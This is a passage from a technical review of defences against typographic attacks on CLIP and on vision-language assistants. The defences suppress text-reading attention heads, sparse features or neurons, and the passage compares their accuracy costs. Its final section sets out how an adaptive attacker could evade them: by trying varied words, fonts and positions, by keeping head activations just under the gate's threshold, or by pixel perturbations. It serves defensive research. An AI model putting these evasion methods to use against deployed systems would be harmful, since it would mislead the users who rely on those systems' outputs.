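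Suppressing the Clarity Score's heads lowers clean accuracy by an average of 0.2 points with the gate, compared with 1.0 without it. On ViT-bigG/14, the gate reduces the loss from 2.9 to 0.4 points. But accuracy on the attacked sets is 0.5 to 5.6 points lower with the gate than with constant suppression. ViT-bigG/14 is a partial exception, because its accuracy on ImageNet-100-Text-D rises from 75.2 to 76.9 per cent. Constant suppression had evidently removed information that this model needed even for pictures with text on them.

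Liu and colleagues say accuracy on clean pictures falls only slightly because these pictures rarely trigger the gate. That depends on the threshold θ. For each model, they tried seven values and kept the one with the best accuracy on a set of attacked pictures. In four of the ten combinations of model and score, the best value was 0.25, the lowest they tried. If a head's activity on clean pictures follows a bell curve, about 40 per cent of them exceed that threshold. In those cases the gate probably fires often, and accuracy on clean pictures falls only slightly mostly because suppressing the head does little harm.

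### Why the cost is small, and what it includes

Suppressing these heads does little harm to CLIP's performance, seemingly in part because recognising words depends on a small number of heads. Hufe and colleagues suppressed between 8 and 29 per model. The random draws show that late heads are not generally dispensable, though a few may be. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found that switching off a single head could improve CLIP's image retrieval by up to 1.2 per cent.

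The second is that text-reading heads do little when a picture contains no text. Hufe and colleagues examined the head with the highest text score in ViT-B. On pictures with added words, it attended strongly to the image patches. On ordinary pictures, it often left most of its attention on the class token, and the exceptions contained watermarks or copyright notices. Suppression puts the head into a state it already approaches on text-free pictures, so the network loses little that it would have used. Naming the object in a photograph seldom requires reading, at least for the classes in ImageNet-100. Reading may matter more for packaged goods or shopfronts, which neither study tests separately.

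Suppressing these heads makes CLIP much worse at reading tasks. Hufe and colleagues asked their suppressed models to pick the word shown in a picture from a list, and accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. With the shorter lists, ViT-B fell from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent and ViT-bigG from 74.8 to 54.5. Hufe and colleagues recommend the suppressed models only where the danger from manipulated text outweighs the value of reading text. Liu and colleagues did not measure this loss of accuracy, and the gate would probably not reduce it much, because text in a picture triggers the gate.

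Cutting the route to the class token is often not enough in assistants that answer questions about pictures. Many of these use a CLIP-style image network, and they often take in all the patch tokens, so the word still reaches the language model. Liu and colleagues therefore set the selected heads' entire output to zero. On the easiest attacked questions, this raised the share of correct answers by about 1 percentage point for Gemma-3 12B and 2 for Qwen3-VL 8B, and made no difference for InternVL3.5 8B. On Gemma-3, zeroing a random set of heads worked as well as zeroing the selected ones on the easy and medium questions. An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), also suppresses heads in such assistants, but finds them with randomly drawn directions instead of a trained dictionary.

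### Sparse features and single neurons

Other researchers have suppressed smaller units than heads. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary that rewrites the 768 numbers in a token as a combination of 49,152 sparse features. To find features that respond to text, they compared each feature's average activation on attacked and clean pictures. They selected those that rose by more than a set amount, then added features with similar directions. Their sensitivity score counts only rises, so it avoids the fault in the patent application's ranking, which also selects units whose activation falls under attack.

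This gave 495 features, about 1 per cent of the total. Setting them to zero raised accuracy from 66 to 72 per cent on RTA-100, from 63 to 67 on PAINT and from 54 to 79 on Disentangling, but lowered it by 0.7 points on ImageNet. Defense-Prefix did about as well, with 73, 66 and 83 per cent on the first three datasets. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 88 per cent on Disentangling but added almost nothing on RTA-100 and PAINT.

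Joseph and colleagues also compared zeroing features with zeroing the network's own neurons, though not on typographic attacks. In one task, CLIP had to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, and hair colour misled it. Zeroing features linked to blond hair raised accuracy on the group CLIP classified least accurately from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent. Zeroing neurons chosen by the same rule raised it to at most 78.9 per cent. The pictures that most strongly activated those neurons had little in common, so each neuron probably responded to several unrelated things. This may be why newer work on CLIP seldom suppresses individual neurons.

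Two exceptions have other aims. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) edits individual neurons in CLIP while it runs, to move abnormally large activations off the image patches. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) masks neurons in vision-language models to see what makes them fail. In one such model, the experimenters had to mask 8 to 26 per cent of the image network's neurons before its perception failed. Neither paper offers evidence about attacks.

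*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) adjusts circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out a task. Adjusting the circuits for text cut the success rate of typographic attacks from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent with large lettering and from 39.4 to 1.6 per cent with small lettering, while clean accuracy fell modestly. Even adjustments in the early layers helped. Hufe and colleagues had found that text becomes readable from the class token only in the second half of the network, but the patches may carry information about the text well before that.

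### Attackers who know which heads are off

Neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack. An attacker could try different words, fonts, sizes and positions on a copy of the suppressed model and keep whatever works. Hufe and colleagues consider testing adaptive attacks infeasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable, so an attacker cannot use gradients to improve a written word in small steps, but trying out variations doesn't require gradients. The test sets use fixed words, many of them drawn at random from the wrong classes, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle an attacker who can choose the words. Hufe and colleagues also warn that someone could design inputs to increase the suppressed heads' attention to the patches, which would make the attack stronger against models that have not suppressed those heads.

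Liu and colleagues describe their defence as a fixed one against a fixed type of attack, but they have evidence that changing the wording would not be enough to evade it. When they replaced real words with scrambled characters, their ranking of heads hardly changed on ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and changed moderately on ViT-H/14 (0.79). The heads appear to respond to how writing looks rather than what it means. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker might still get past the defence with heavy distortion, handwriting or very faint text, or by exploiting heads just below the selection cutoff. The sticky notes in their test photographs give some evidence about handwriting, but not about handwriting chosen to avoid the selected heads.

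An attacker could also target the gate. A word that keeps each selected head's output just under its threshold would work as if there were no defence, and anyone with the model's weights and a set of clean images could estimate the thresholds. An attacker could instead perturb the image's pixels. Constant suppression is a fixed mask, so the network's gradients stay usable, and the perturbation could act through the many heads left on. Neither study measures robust accuracy under such an attack.
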